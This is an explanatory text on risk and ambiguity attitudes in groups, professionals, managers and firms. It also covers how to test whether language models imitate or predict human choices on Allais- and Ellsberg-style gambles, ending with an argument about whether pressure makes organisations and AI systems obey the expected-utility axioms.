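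The voting rule can also affect how cautious a group's members are. Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2014), in *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment or alone?*, found that people in groups that needed unanimity were significantly less averse to known risks than people in groups that used majority voting. The difference for ambiguity was similar but could have been due to chance. Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether groups take more risks than individuals, so a forecaster should not apply a general correction for group decisions.

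Directors deciding on a merger discuss it together, which may bring them closer to neutrality, but they are also responsible for shareholders, which may move them further from it. No experiment described here measures both effects together at the scale of a merger. A forecaster could ask each director about bets on approval and refusal before the meeting and again afterwards. If each director's two answers add up to 85% before and 95% after, the discussion has removed most of the shortfall from 100%, and a forecast based on the first answers would overstate the directors' caution.

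### What students can tell us about everyone else

Most of these findings concern students, so a forecaster needs to know how students compare with other people. The Dutch students who nearly all obeyed the axiom with small payoffs were part of a larger project, in which the researchers also put Allais's two questions to 1,426 members of a panel representing the Dutch population.

| Payoffs | Share who broke the axiom |
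|---|---|
| Imaginary, €1 million and €5 million | 49.5% |
| Imaginary, €5 and €25 | 19.6% |
| Real, €5 and €25 | 25.6% |

In each version, the share was about 15 percentage points lower among students, but the differences between versions were almost the same. Experiments with students may therefore correctly show what makes the failure more or less common, but understate how common it is. Fréchette reviewed experiments on different groups of people and similarly concluded that the direction of an effect usually carries over from students, but its size sometimes doesn't.

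In the Dutch panel, people with jobs, more education or higher incomes broke the axiom less often. After allowing for such differences, people who held financial assets broke it about 8 percentage points less often than others. But education made no difference when the payoffs were in the millions, which is the version closest to a board's decisions. So it isn't safe to assume that executives obey the axiom, even though they usually belong to all of these groups. The researchers suspect that people made more mistakes with sums they had never handled. A manager who approves millions every month may do better, but the panel can't show this. As in Nairobi, most people took the riskier option both times when the payoffs were small.

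### Traders and politicians

*A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders* (List and Haigh, 2005) compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles* (Abel, 2025) gives the choices used in that comparison.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First question | $7 for sure | 20% chance of $10, 75% chance of $7 |
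| Second question | 25% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $10 |

The two questions are the same except that one adds a 75% chance of $7 to both options. The prizes are close together, which usually makes the Allais pattern more common. List and Haigh found the pattern in both groups, but less often among the traders.

This is some evidence that professionals break the axiom less, but it doesn't show that trading taught them to obey it. People who already obey it may be more likely to become traders or to last in the job. The stakes of $7 and $10 were also trivial for anyone who trades for a living, which gave traders a good reason to maximise the average payoff by choosing the riskier option in both questions. A trader might still pay extra for certainty when her annual bonus is at risk.

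Other evidence on experience is mixed. *Field Experiments in Markets* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2016) concludes that many departures from standard theory disappear among experienced traders. *In a league of their own*, a review of how politicians decide, cites studies on both sides and adds that politicians differ from other people partly because they choose to stand, parties choose them and voters elect them. Professionals may also differ from other people in their attitudes to risk without breaking any axiom. *Higher Order Risk Attitudes of Financial Experts* (2022) found 173 people in the financial industry more willing to take risks than a representative sample and a group of students.

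Elected politicians are a useful comparison for directors because they make large decisions for other people. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, gave politicians a questionnaire on public issues and found that changes in wording still affected their answers. An earlier version of the study also tested the common ratio effect. The politicians' choices violated expected utility, though they seemed closer to it than those of students. The politicians were also less cautious than the students about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses.

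*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, by contrast, found in experiments that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were as prone to common anomalies in choice as other people, or more so. The two studies used different tasks and comparison groups, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Together they give forecasters no reason to assume that holding office removes these anomalies.

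### Insurers and unclear odds

Insurance underwriters price uncertain risks for a living, so ambiguity aversion among them would be hard to dismiss as inexperience. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues studied this in several surveys. In one, published in the 1990s, 171 underwriters at 43 American companies stated premiums for imaginary risks, including an earthquake and a leaking underground tank. When both the probability and the size of the loss were unclear, average premiums were about 1.4 to 1.8 times those for a comparable risk where both were known. Fewer than a fifth of the underwriters approached for the survey replied.

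These premiums help forecast an insurer's prices, but they do not prove that underwriters break the sure-thing principle. An insurer usually sells many similar policies, so an error in its estimate affects all of them. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a known and independent 1% chance of a claim. It expects 10 claims, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5% for every policy, the insurer still expects 10 claims, but the standard deviation rises to about 6. A risk-averse insurer that maximises expected utility should charge more in the second case.

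An ambiguity test would have to remove this shared risk. A researcher could ask the underwriter to price a single policy that is small compared with the insurer's capital, or to value bets both on and against the same claim, as with the director and the regulator. Even then, an underwriter might ask for a higher price because she fears having to explain a loss that nobody could have estimated. That fear would raise her employer's price whether or not she dislikes ambiguity herself.

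### How managers describe risk

Executives don't seem to think about risk the way the theory represents it. In 1987, James March and Zur Shapira brought together interviews and questionnaires on the subject. In one set of interviews with about 50 American and Israeli executives, 80% considered only bad outcomes when they judged how risky something was. Many paid more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely the loss was. They also thought they could control risk, and distinguished taking good risks from gambling.

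Managers' choices can fit the theory even if they don't think in its terms, so these interviews can't refute it. A manager who says she ignores a 1% chance might still reject projects when that chance rises to 5%. The interviews are more useful for designing questions. If managers focus on the largest possible loss, for example, a forecaster should ask them to choose between projects with similar average payoffs but different worst cases.

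March and Shapira also found that managers expected to take more risks after falling short of a target and fewer after reaching it, unless the firm's survival was in danger. This resembles prospect theory, with the target as the reference point, but it also fits ordinary career concerns.

In 1966, Ralph Swalm reported on choices that executives made between imaginary investments of their companies' money. He used these choices to draw a utility curve for each executive. Executives in the same company had very different curves, and some would turn down investments with a high average return to avoid a modest chance of loss. Their attitudes to risk seemed to depend more on the sums they usually handled than on what the company could afford to lose.

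Such differences don't violate the axioms, but they mean a forecaster can't treat the company's attitude to risk as one number. The company may reject a project if one division evaluates it and accept the same project if another does.

### The same project seen from two levels

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that managers choose too timidly because they evaluate projects one at a time, as if each were the only risk the firm would ever take. They also forecast too optimistically, because they concentrate on the current plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. The two mistakes can partly offset each other, so correcting only one may leave the firm worse off.

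Suppose a manager rejects a project with a 50% chance of gaining 4 million and a 50% chance of losing 1 million. Head office holds twenty independent projects with the same odds. If k of them succeed, the total result in millions is

4k − (20 − k) = 5k − 20.

The firm breaks even with four successes and loses money with three or fewer. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of successes and failures, 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 have three successes or fewer. The chance of an overall loss is therefore about 0.13%.

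| | One project | Twenty projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | Gain of 1.5 million | Gain of 30 million |
| Chance of a loss | 50% | 0.13% |
| Worst possible result | Loss of 1 million | Loss of 20 million |

Taking all twenty projects gives the firm about a 98% chance of gaining at least 10 million. If twenty managers each decide on one project, with a 30% chance of accepting it, a forecaster should expect the firm to take six projects and gain 9 million on average. If head office decides on all twenty as a package, the forecaster should expect it to take them all.

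But if managers choose which projects to propose, head office will see only the six they like, so having it approve projects isn't enough to change the forecast. A forecaster who asks the chief executive about risk but doesn't ask who filters the proposals will predict far too many projects.

Whether the manager would accept the twenty projects if she considered them together depends on why she rejected one. In 1963, Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred of them. Samuelson showed that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, must also refuse the series.

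The exponential utility function from the previous section shows how strong this result is. A manager with a constant risk tolerance of 1 million considers one project as bad as a sure loss of about 310,000, so she should consider twenty as bad as a sure loss of about 6.3 million, even though they almost certainly make money. Hardly anyone would agree with her. If a manager rejects one project but accepts the package, the better explanation is usually that she judges projects in isolation, or that her risk tolerance depends on how much money she has to work with.

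Head office may not need to package the projects together. With a constant risk tolerance of 6 million, equal to the three partners' combined tolerance in the previous section, it values a single project at about 1 million and would accept each one on its own. Moving the decision up to head office can therefore change the forecast simply because more money backs the decision.

Ordinary loss aversion also doesn't explain the manager's refusal very well. With its 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts that she would accept the project even when she considers it by itself. To reject it with the same curvature and probability weighting, she would have to weigh losses more than 3.1 times as heavily as gains, compared with the standard 2.25. This is possible, but a forecaster should also check how the project would affect her personally.

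Suppose a success would earn her a bonus of half a year's pay. After a failure, she would have a 25% chance of losing her job, which would cost her three years' pay. If success and failure are equally likely, accepting gains her an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 years' pay and costs her an average of 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.375 years' pay. She should reject it even if she is not averse to risk, loss or ambiguity.

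In *Misbehaving* (2015), the economist Richard Thaler describes putting a similar case to 23 executives of one company. Each was asked to imagine a project with an even chance of gaining 2 million or losing 1 million. Only three said they would accept. The chief executive, who was in the room, wanted all 23 projects. One executive who refused explained that he might get a modest bonus if his project succeeded but lose his job if it failed. This is an anecdote about imaginary choices, but his explanation suggests that a different contract might have changed his answer.

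Haigh and List's *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* tested whether people take less risk when they review their results more often. In the standard version, people bet part of their money on a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake, and otherwise lose the stake. A single bet loses money two thirds of the time, but three equal bets together lose money only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. People who see and decide on three rounds at once usually bet more. The Chicago traders showed this tendency more strongly than students did, although they showed the Allais pattern less strongly. Experience with risk may therefore reduce one departure from the theory without reducing another. The experiment can't show how managers treat projects that take years to pay off.

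The figure of 0.13% depends heavily on the projects being independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession that makes every project fail, and that otherwise each has a 62.5% chance of success. A single project still succeeds half the time, so a manager evaluating one project sees no difference. But the chance that the package loses money rises to about 20%, and the loss would nearly always be the full 20 million. A head office that knows this might reasonably take fewer projects.

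The forecast also depends on whether the 50% chance of success is right. If managers are as optimistic as Kahneman and Lovallo believed and the true chance is 25%, each project still gains 250,000 on average, but twenty independent projects would have about a 23% chance of an overall loss. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether head office accepts the managers' estimates or reduces them using results from earlier projects.

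### What company records can and cannot show

Records of what firms did involve real stakes, but they rarely show which options managers turned down. In 1980, Edward Bowman reported that, within most of the American industries he examined, firms with higher average returns had less variable returns. This was surprising because investors usually expect more risk to bring a higher return. In 1988, Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas proposed an explanation from prospect theory: managers treat the typical return in their industry as a target, and those below it feel that they are losing and take risks to catch up. They found that more variable returns went with lower average returns mainly among firms below the typical level, and with higher average returns among firms above it.

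Chance alone could produce part of this pattern. Two identical firms might usually earn 10% a year and occasionally lose 20%. Suppose that over five years, one has no bad year, so its average is 10% and its returns don't vary. The other has one bad year, so its average falls to 4% and its standard deviation rises to 12 points. The less profitable firm looks riskier, although its managers made the same choices. Measuring risk by the variation in later years' returns would reduce this problem.

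Bonuses can also lead managers to take risks when they would otherwise miss a target. Suppose a manager receives a bonus only if her division earns at least 10 million. A safe plan will earn 9 million. A risky one has a 30% chance of earning 12 million and otherwise earns 3 million, for an average of 5.7 million. If she cares only about the bonus, she will choose the risky plan whatever her attitude to risk, because the safe plan cannot reach the target. If the target were 8 million, she would choose the safe plan, which is certain to reach it. If we look only at the division's profits, she seems to seek risk below the target and avoid it above. But in both cases she is choosing the better chance of the same bonus, which breaks no axiom.

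The owners of a firm in trouble can have the same incentive. If the firm owes 10 million and its assets are worth 8 million, a safe plan that keeps the assets at 8 million gives the owners nothing. A gamble might raise the assets above 10 million and leave the owners something, and with limited liability the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

Managers' careers also affect the records. A manager who expects to lose her job after another poor year has little to lose from a risky plan, while one with a secure position may avoid any project that could embarrass her. Failing firms may also replace cautious managers with bold ones. A researcher who compares a firm before and after such a change would see more risk-taking when the firm is below its target, even if neither manager's preferences changed. A database that leaves out bankrupt firms will also overstate how often gambles succeed.

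A forecaster can tell some of these explanations apart with the firm's internal papers. Minutes and rejected proposals show the alternatives, and employment contracts show what each outcome meant for the manager. The most useful cases are those in which only the target or only the pay rule changed. The forecaster can also ask the manager what she would advise another company to do with the same project. If she would reject it for her own firm but recommend it to the other, she probably fears the consequences for herself more than the risk to the firm.

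While incentives stay the same, a forecaster may predict well without knowing which explanation is right, since a manager who gambled when she was below last year's target may well do it again. The explanation matters when the firm changes its rules. Suppose the firm replaces the bonus with 5% of the division's profit. The safe plan now pays the manager 450,000, while the risky one has a 30% chance of paying her 600,000 and otherwise pays 150,000. She should stop gambling if the old contract was the cause, but if she gambled because falling short of the target felt like a loss, she may continue as long as head office keeps announcing the target.

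## Testing an AI system that imitates people

A forecaster who has few records of a manager's decisions might use a language model, an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. It can answer questions about gambles, as students do in experiments, for much less money. How useful its answers are depends on how the forecaster uses it.

Suppose the manager must choose between a project that yields 3 million for sure and one with an 80% chance of 4 million. The forecaster can ask the model which project it would choose, or describe the manager and ask which project the manager will choose. She can also train the model further on thousands of real people's choices (fine-tuning), then ask it to predict or play the manager. Success in one of these uses does not guarantee success in another. For example, a model that obeys every axiom in its own choices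 may give good advice but poorly imitate a manager who breaks them.

### Why human text need not pass on human choices

A system that learns from human writing may not pick up human habits of choice, because people seldom write down which of two gambles they took. They write advice, textbooks and explanations, much of which recommends working out the average payoff. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) add in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that editing removes many mistakes from published text before a model learns from it.

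A model may have memorised the results of famous experiments. Many textbooks print Allais's questions with the usual answers, so a model may reproduce the pattern for 1 million and 5 million but not for other amounts.

Predicting human choices may not require a model trained on human text. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small model trained only on arithmetic problems such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The numbers it computed internally for each gamble helped to predict what people chose, especially when probabilities and amounts appeared in its training problems about as often as they do in real life. The internal numbers of LLaMA-1-65B, a much larger model trained on text, predicted people's choices poorly unless researchers fine-tuned it on such choices.

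Later training can make a model's choices more or less like people's. Developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, conjecture that this makes its preferences more human. Training in mathematics seems to do the opposite. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared different versions of the same open models and found that those trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like someone who takes the higher average payoff. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. If they calculate each option's average payoff in those steps, they tend to choose the option with the highest one.

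### Models that choose for themselves

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several models against all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question twice with the options swapped, and look for a definite answer that stays the same |
| Transitivity | Ask about all three pairs from a set of three options, and look for cycles |
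| Continuity | Offer $20 for sure or a gamble between $30 and $10, raise the chance of $30 in steps of 5 points, and look for a single switch |
| Independence | Compare two lotteries, mix both with the same third lottery, and compare them again |

Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than those that didn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise money. One independence question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money would choose the first, including people who make the Allais choices. A high score on such questions shows that a model can follow an instruction, but not how it would answer the Allais questions.

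Other tests in the study set no goal. In one, the researchers offered a choice between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose average payoff was up to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became higher. These gambles had winning chances of 30% to 70%, so they don't show how the model treats small chances of winning, where the common ratio effect is strongest in people. The model's estimated probability weighting was close to a straight line, and it showed little loss aversion.

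The models strongly preferred known odds, even with reasoning. They could draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in an unknown mixture, and they won if they drew red from either. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. One exception, a version of Olmo3-7B, seemed neutral, but it mostly chose based on the order of the options.

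Tak and colleagues call a preference for the known urn ambiguity aversion, but a model that maximises expected utility could also choose that urn in their test, for either of two reasons. If it treats red and black as equally likely in the unknown urn, it is indifferent between the urns and may always break the tie by choosing the known one. If it treats red as less likely in the unknown urn, it should prefer the known one. To rule out both explanations, the forecaster has to ask about bets on black as well and offer a slightly larger prize for the unknown urn, as Baillon and colleagues did with people.

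Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles, which were similar to the classic ones but not identical. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with always taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. Models built mainly for conversation were less consistent, and their choices often depended on which option came first. They were slightly more like people, but even the closest leading model's choices correlated at only 0.42 with the human answers. The experiment used just three basic pairs of gambles, on which people depart unusually far from choosing the higher average payoff, so the gap between models and people may be smaller on other gambles.

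When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, the leading models became more like people and less like maximisers of the average payoff, while people moved closer to maximising it.

Bini and colleagues got a more favourable result with older models. On six published questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the usual human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. But these questions are well known, so a larger model may simply have remembered more of the answers. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that newer OpenAI models took more risks in a gambling task, which made them more like people. But they also came to give losses less weight than equal gains, and the models' choices varied less than people's.

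### Risk attitudes, useless options and incentives

With models, a forecaster can sometimes see choice noise directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve models choose between investments by giving only a label such as A or B. A model computes a score for each label before producing one. The logistic rule, which only approximates choice noise in people, is exact here, with d equal to the difference between two scores divided by a setting called temperature. If A's score is higher by 1 and no other label is possible, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Raising the temperature can therefore make a model look as noisy as people without making its preferences more human.

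All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's test were averse to risk, to different degrees, while Qwen3-4B had been close to neutral in the other test. The difference may come from the questions. Buchanan and Foster described each investment by its average return and standard deviation and gave the models no room to reason, whereas the other test listed the payoffs and let the model calculate.

The twelve models ranked investments consistently, but irrelevant details affected how strongly they preferred one to another. Adding a third, plainly worse investment could change the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster call this a violation of the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". That condition is separate from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing each of two lotteries with a third. A model could satisfy the first condition and still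 violate the axiom by making the Allais choices.

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a human-looking answer can mislead. It uses the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the average payoff, which is therefore infinite, yet people usually offer only a small sum to play. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of 28 models also made finite offers, and the median was $10.

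The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses, which cut its average payoff to $21. A person who would pay $10 for the full game has no reason to pay more for the shortened one, but 26 of the 28 models offered the average payoff. At least half of the models had offered $10 or less for the full game, so at least 12 of them offered more once the largest prizes were removed. Their low offers for the full game probably didn't reflect a stable attitude to risk, and a forecaster who saw only those offers would have had no warning that the models would offer more for the shortened game.

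A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may not affect its work on another task. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A utility ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the others. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct appeal to work hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

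The models may not have treated the promised funding as real. That would be just as much of a problem for a forecaster who tells a model to play a manager whose bonus depends on a project, because a described bonus may not influence the model the way a real one influences the manager.

### Measuring consistency without an answer key

A tester can check whether a set of answers fits any beliefs and utilities, even though nobody can say which of two reasonable gambles is correct. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models this way, using theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Each theorem states that choices meet certain conditions if and only if some probabilities, some utility function or both would explain them. Andrews uses versions that apply to a finite list of answers.

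The simplest one, by de Finetti, concerns probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to a regulator approving a merger and 45% to the regulator refusing it. At those odds, a gambler could buy a bet on each outcome, each with a prize of 50 cents, for 20 cents and 22.5 cents. She would collect 50 cents whatever the regulator decided, a guaranteed profit of 7.5 cents per dollar of total prizes. Andrews measures inconsistency by the largest such profit, which is zero if the probabilities of approval and refusal add up to 100%.

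A theorem by Sydney Afriat does the same for spending decisions. It gives a score of up to 1 for how closely a set of purchases fits some utility function. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments, though the tasks were simple. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito tests beliefs and utilities together, so it is the closest of these to Savage's theory.

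Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because its answers as a cautious pensioner need not agree with its answers as a trader. He also warns that a model can be perfectly consistent and have terrible goals. A model that imitates people should match their consistency score on the same questions, so a perfect score may be a bad sign. About half the Dutch panel broke the independence axiom when the imaginary payoffs were in the millions, so a faithful copy of that group should break it about as often.

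A single score also can't show why a model departs from the theory. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely choices follow expected utility, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximisation. Helzner tried the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly with Ellsberg-style urns, and stresses that it is not a test of ambiguity aversion. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) instead tests separate skills, each with its own right answer. Users can decide how to grade the results, and can reward human biases instead of penalising them.

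### Models that predict people

Liu and colleagues asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems where the actual choices were known. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that paid more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that option. If each option has the higher average half the time, these correlations correspond roughly to agreement in 97% and 74% of problems. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would almost always choose the option with the higher average payoff, but people often chose the other one.

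Asking for an immediate answer did not solve the problem. GPT-4 Turbo's quick predictions seemed to treat people as rational in some cases and to ignore the probabilities completely in others. Reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised its average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Error can rise even as correlation improves if a model gives the same answer every time it is asked about the same choice. If 60% of people choose an option and the model predicts that everyone will, the squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 50%.

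People make a similar mistake about one another. When Liu and colleagues asked models to infer someone's preferences from her choices, GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's. A forecaster may therefore find a model's account of a manager convincing because it matches the forecaster's own assumptions. In one variation, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, and these predictions were closer to what people had actually chosen than its predictions about people were.

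These models are now old, and newer ones have been tested only indirectly. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues studied followed the average payoff about as closely as GPT-4o's predictions did, but they were choosing for themselves rather than predicting people's choices. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing prediction by telling their 28 models to answer as a human decision maker would. The instruction often lowered the models' offers, but most of the patterns that differed from human behaviour remained. A forecaster should assume that her own model has the same problem until a test shows otherwise. Liu and colleagues also used no problems with unknown odds, so their results can't show whether models anticipate the Ellsberg choices.

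Describing a person in more detail can introduce a new error. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act as someone who was afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, however attractive. Fear usually makes people more cautious, but they still respond to the payoffs. A model given the description "the manager is risk-averse" may similarly turn a mild tendency into a fixed rule.

### Models fine-tuned on human choices

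Fine-tuning deals with the problem more directly, because the model learns from what people did rather than what they wrote. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, some of which involved gambles. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original model did, and in almost every experiment it also beat models that psychologists had designed for the task. It also did well in some experiments with new stories or a changed structure.

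Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed or replaced the task instructions. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original answers better than psychologists' models did, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues objected that predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating that person. In the main tests, Centaur saw each participant's real earlier choices. If a manager has taken the safer option nine times, the tenth choice is easy to guess. When Centaur had to generate a whole series of choices itself, its behaviour diverged from people's.

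The second objection matters little to a forecaster who has a manager's earlier choices and wants only to predict the next one, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to create five imaginary directors and see how they vote.

Fine-tuning can also give a model a chosen attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to target levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched them closely. But each target was a single number in a simple utility function, so the result doesn't show that the same method could make a model imitate a manager who makes the Allais choices.

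Tests of simulated individuals have had mixed results. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a model each transcript and told it to answer as that person. On a general survey, the simulated people reproduced the real answers 85% as accurately as the real people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. They did less well in economic games, which involved sharing and trust rather than gambles. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared such "digital twins" with the people they imitated in 19 studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did.

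An AI system can also match people's average choices while choosing in a different way. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models that learned from repeated outcomes made about the same choices overall as people. But they gave far too much weight to the latest results, so they reacted to particular events very differently from people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), context affected the models' shopping choices much as it affects people's, but the models' sensitivity to features such as price did not vary as people's does.

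### How a simulated committee can go wrong

Suppose a forecaster simulates a five-member board that must answer both questions in an Allais pair. In the table, S means the safer option and R the riskier one.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Real board | S, S, S, S, R | S, S, R, R, R |
| Simulated board | S, S, S, R, R | S, S, S, R, R |

Both boards choose the safer option in 6 of 10 answers, so they match perfectly on a test that measures only this average. But two of the real directors show the Allais pattern and switch from the safer option to the riskier one, so the real board votes four to one for the safer option and then three to two for the riskier one. Nobody on the simulated board switches, so the forecaster predicts the safer option both times.

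Checking only one side of a bet can hide the Ellsberg pattern in the same way. Suppose all five real directors treat a bet on the regulator's approval like a 40% chance of winning and a bet on refusal like a 45% chance. Five simulated directors maximise expected utility and put the probability of approval at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. If the forecaster compares only the bets on approval, both groups average 40%. On refusal, the simulated directors average 60%, compared with 45% for the real ones. If each director can choose between a bet on refusal and a lottery with a 50% chance of the same prize, every real director takes the lottery, while four simulated directors take the bet and the fifth is indifferent.

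Comparing the averages for every question is safer but still not enough, because opposite patterns can cancel out. If half of a group avoids unknown odds when betting on either colour and half seeks them on both, 50% choose the known urn each time. A simulated group in which half the members expect few red balls in the unknown urn and half expect few black ones gives the same percentages, although none violates expected utility. To tell the groups apart, the forecaster has to look at each member's answers together.

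A simulated board may also agree too readily. *Rationality Check!* (2025) describes groups of language models as more homogeneous than human society. Suppose 60% of managers would choose the safer project, but a model playing a typical manager always chooses it. Five copies of the model would vote for it unanimously. Five managers chosen at random would produce a majority for it 68% of the time, but a unanimous vote for it only 8% of the time. The simulation's error is therefore much larger for a board that requires unanimity than for one that decides by majority.

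### Running the test

The test should use new numbers so the model can't rely on published answers. In the pairs below, the chooser gets nothing in any outcome the table doesn't list.

| | Safer or known option | Riskier or unknown option |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | $3,100 for sure | 76% chance of $4,300 |
| 1b | 25% chance of $3,100 | 19% chance of $4,300 |
| 2a | $3,600 for sure | 29% chance of $3,800, 70% chance of $3,600 |
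| 2b | 30% chance of $3,600 | 29% chance of $3,800 |
| 3a | $50 if you draw green from a bag of 24 green and 24 white counters | $51 if you draw green from a bag of 48 green and white counters in an unknown mixture |
| 3b | $50 if you draw white from the known bag | $51 if you draw white from the unknown bag |

In the first two pairs, anyone who maximises the average payoff takes the riskier option every time. Prospect theory with its 1992 parameters predicts the safer option in 1a and 2a and the riskier one in 1b and 2b. In the third pair, as in the earlier test with two chips in a bag, nobody who maximises expected utility takes the known bag both times. The questions should state that the unknown bag's contents stay the same for both choices and that nobody who knows those contents chose the winning colour.

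The forecaster should ask each question with the options in both orders and report the results separately. A model that always takes the first option will seem evenly divided if she averages the two orders. She also needs many answers to each question, because even with 100 answers, a share near 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. At a temperature of zero, a model will usually give the same answer each time, which shows that one option scored higher but not that the preference is strong.

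Noise can produce these patterns in a model's answers too. If a model answers both questions of a pair at random, a quarter of its pairs will show the Allais pattern and another quarter the reverse. A forecaster simulating individuals should therefore give each one a fixed description, repeat the questions, and check whether the same simulated people show the same pattern again.

The forecaster should run every test with reasoning switched on and off, where the model allows it. Reasoning is likely to suit a model that will make the decision itself. If the model will be used to predict people, she should choose the setting by comparing its answers with those of people like the manager, who need to answer the same questions in the same wording. She can use some of these human answers to choose the model, instructions and settings, and should keep the rest for an out-of-sample test.

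The comparison should cover how many people choose each option, how many give each combination of answers to a pair of questions, and how the answers change when a detail changes. For example, the forecaster could replace "nothing" with $1 and see whether people and the model react alike. The St. Petersburg bids resembled human bids until the researchers changed the game, so a model should also match people on altered questions before it passes.

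To predict one particular manager, the forecaster can give the model some of her answers and ask it to predict the rest. The forecaster should then repeat the test, giving the model another person's answers but still asking it to predict the manager's. If the predictions are just as good, the model is describing people in general and has learned nothing about her. The model should also predict better than expected utility with noise and prospect theory with noise, both fitted to the same answers, because these are cheaper to run and easier to check. The forecaster should record the exact version of the model and repeat the test when the developer replaces it, since further training can change its choices.

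## Whether pressure makes organisations and AI systems obey the axioms

Teams, traders and language models all break the axioms to some extent. Many people still use expected utility to predict what powerful agents will do, because they expect pressure to remove the violations. If breaking an axiom lets others take your money, competition should ruin firms that do it, managers should learn to avoid it, and AI developers should build systems that obey the axiom.

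Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out and then rejects an argument that future AI systems at least as capable as people will obey all four axioms, and so choose as if maximising expected utility. The argument starts from the claim that anyone who breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off. It adds that developers will work hard to make their systems competent and will abandon the ones that aren't, so the systems that remain should not accept such trades and should therefore obey the axioms. Steve Omohundro suggested an argument like this in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. It applies to companies too, if competitors and shareholders take the place of developers.

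### Taking money from an Allais chooser

Suppose a manager who shows the Allais pattern has an 11% chance of winning 1 million. One of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn, and she wins if it is any of tickets 90 to 100. She prefers a 10% chance of 5 million, so she pays a dealer 1,000 to swap. She now wins 5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on the rest.

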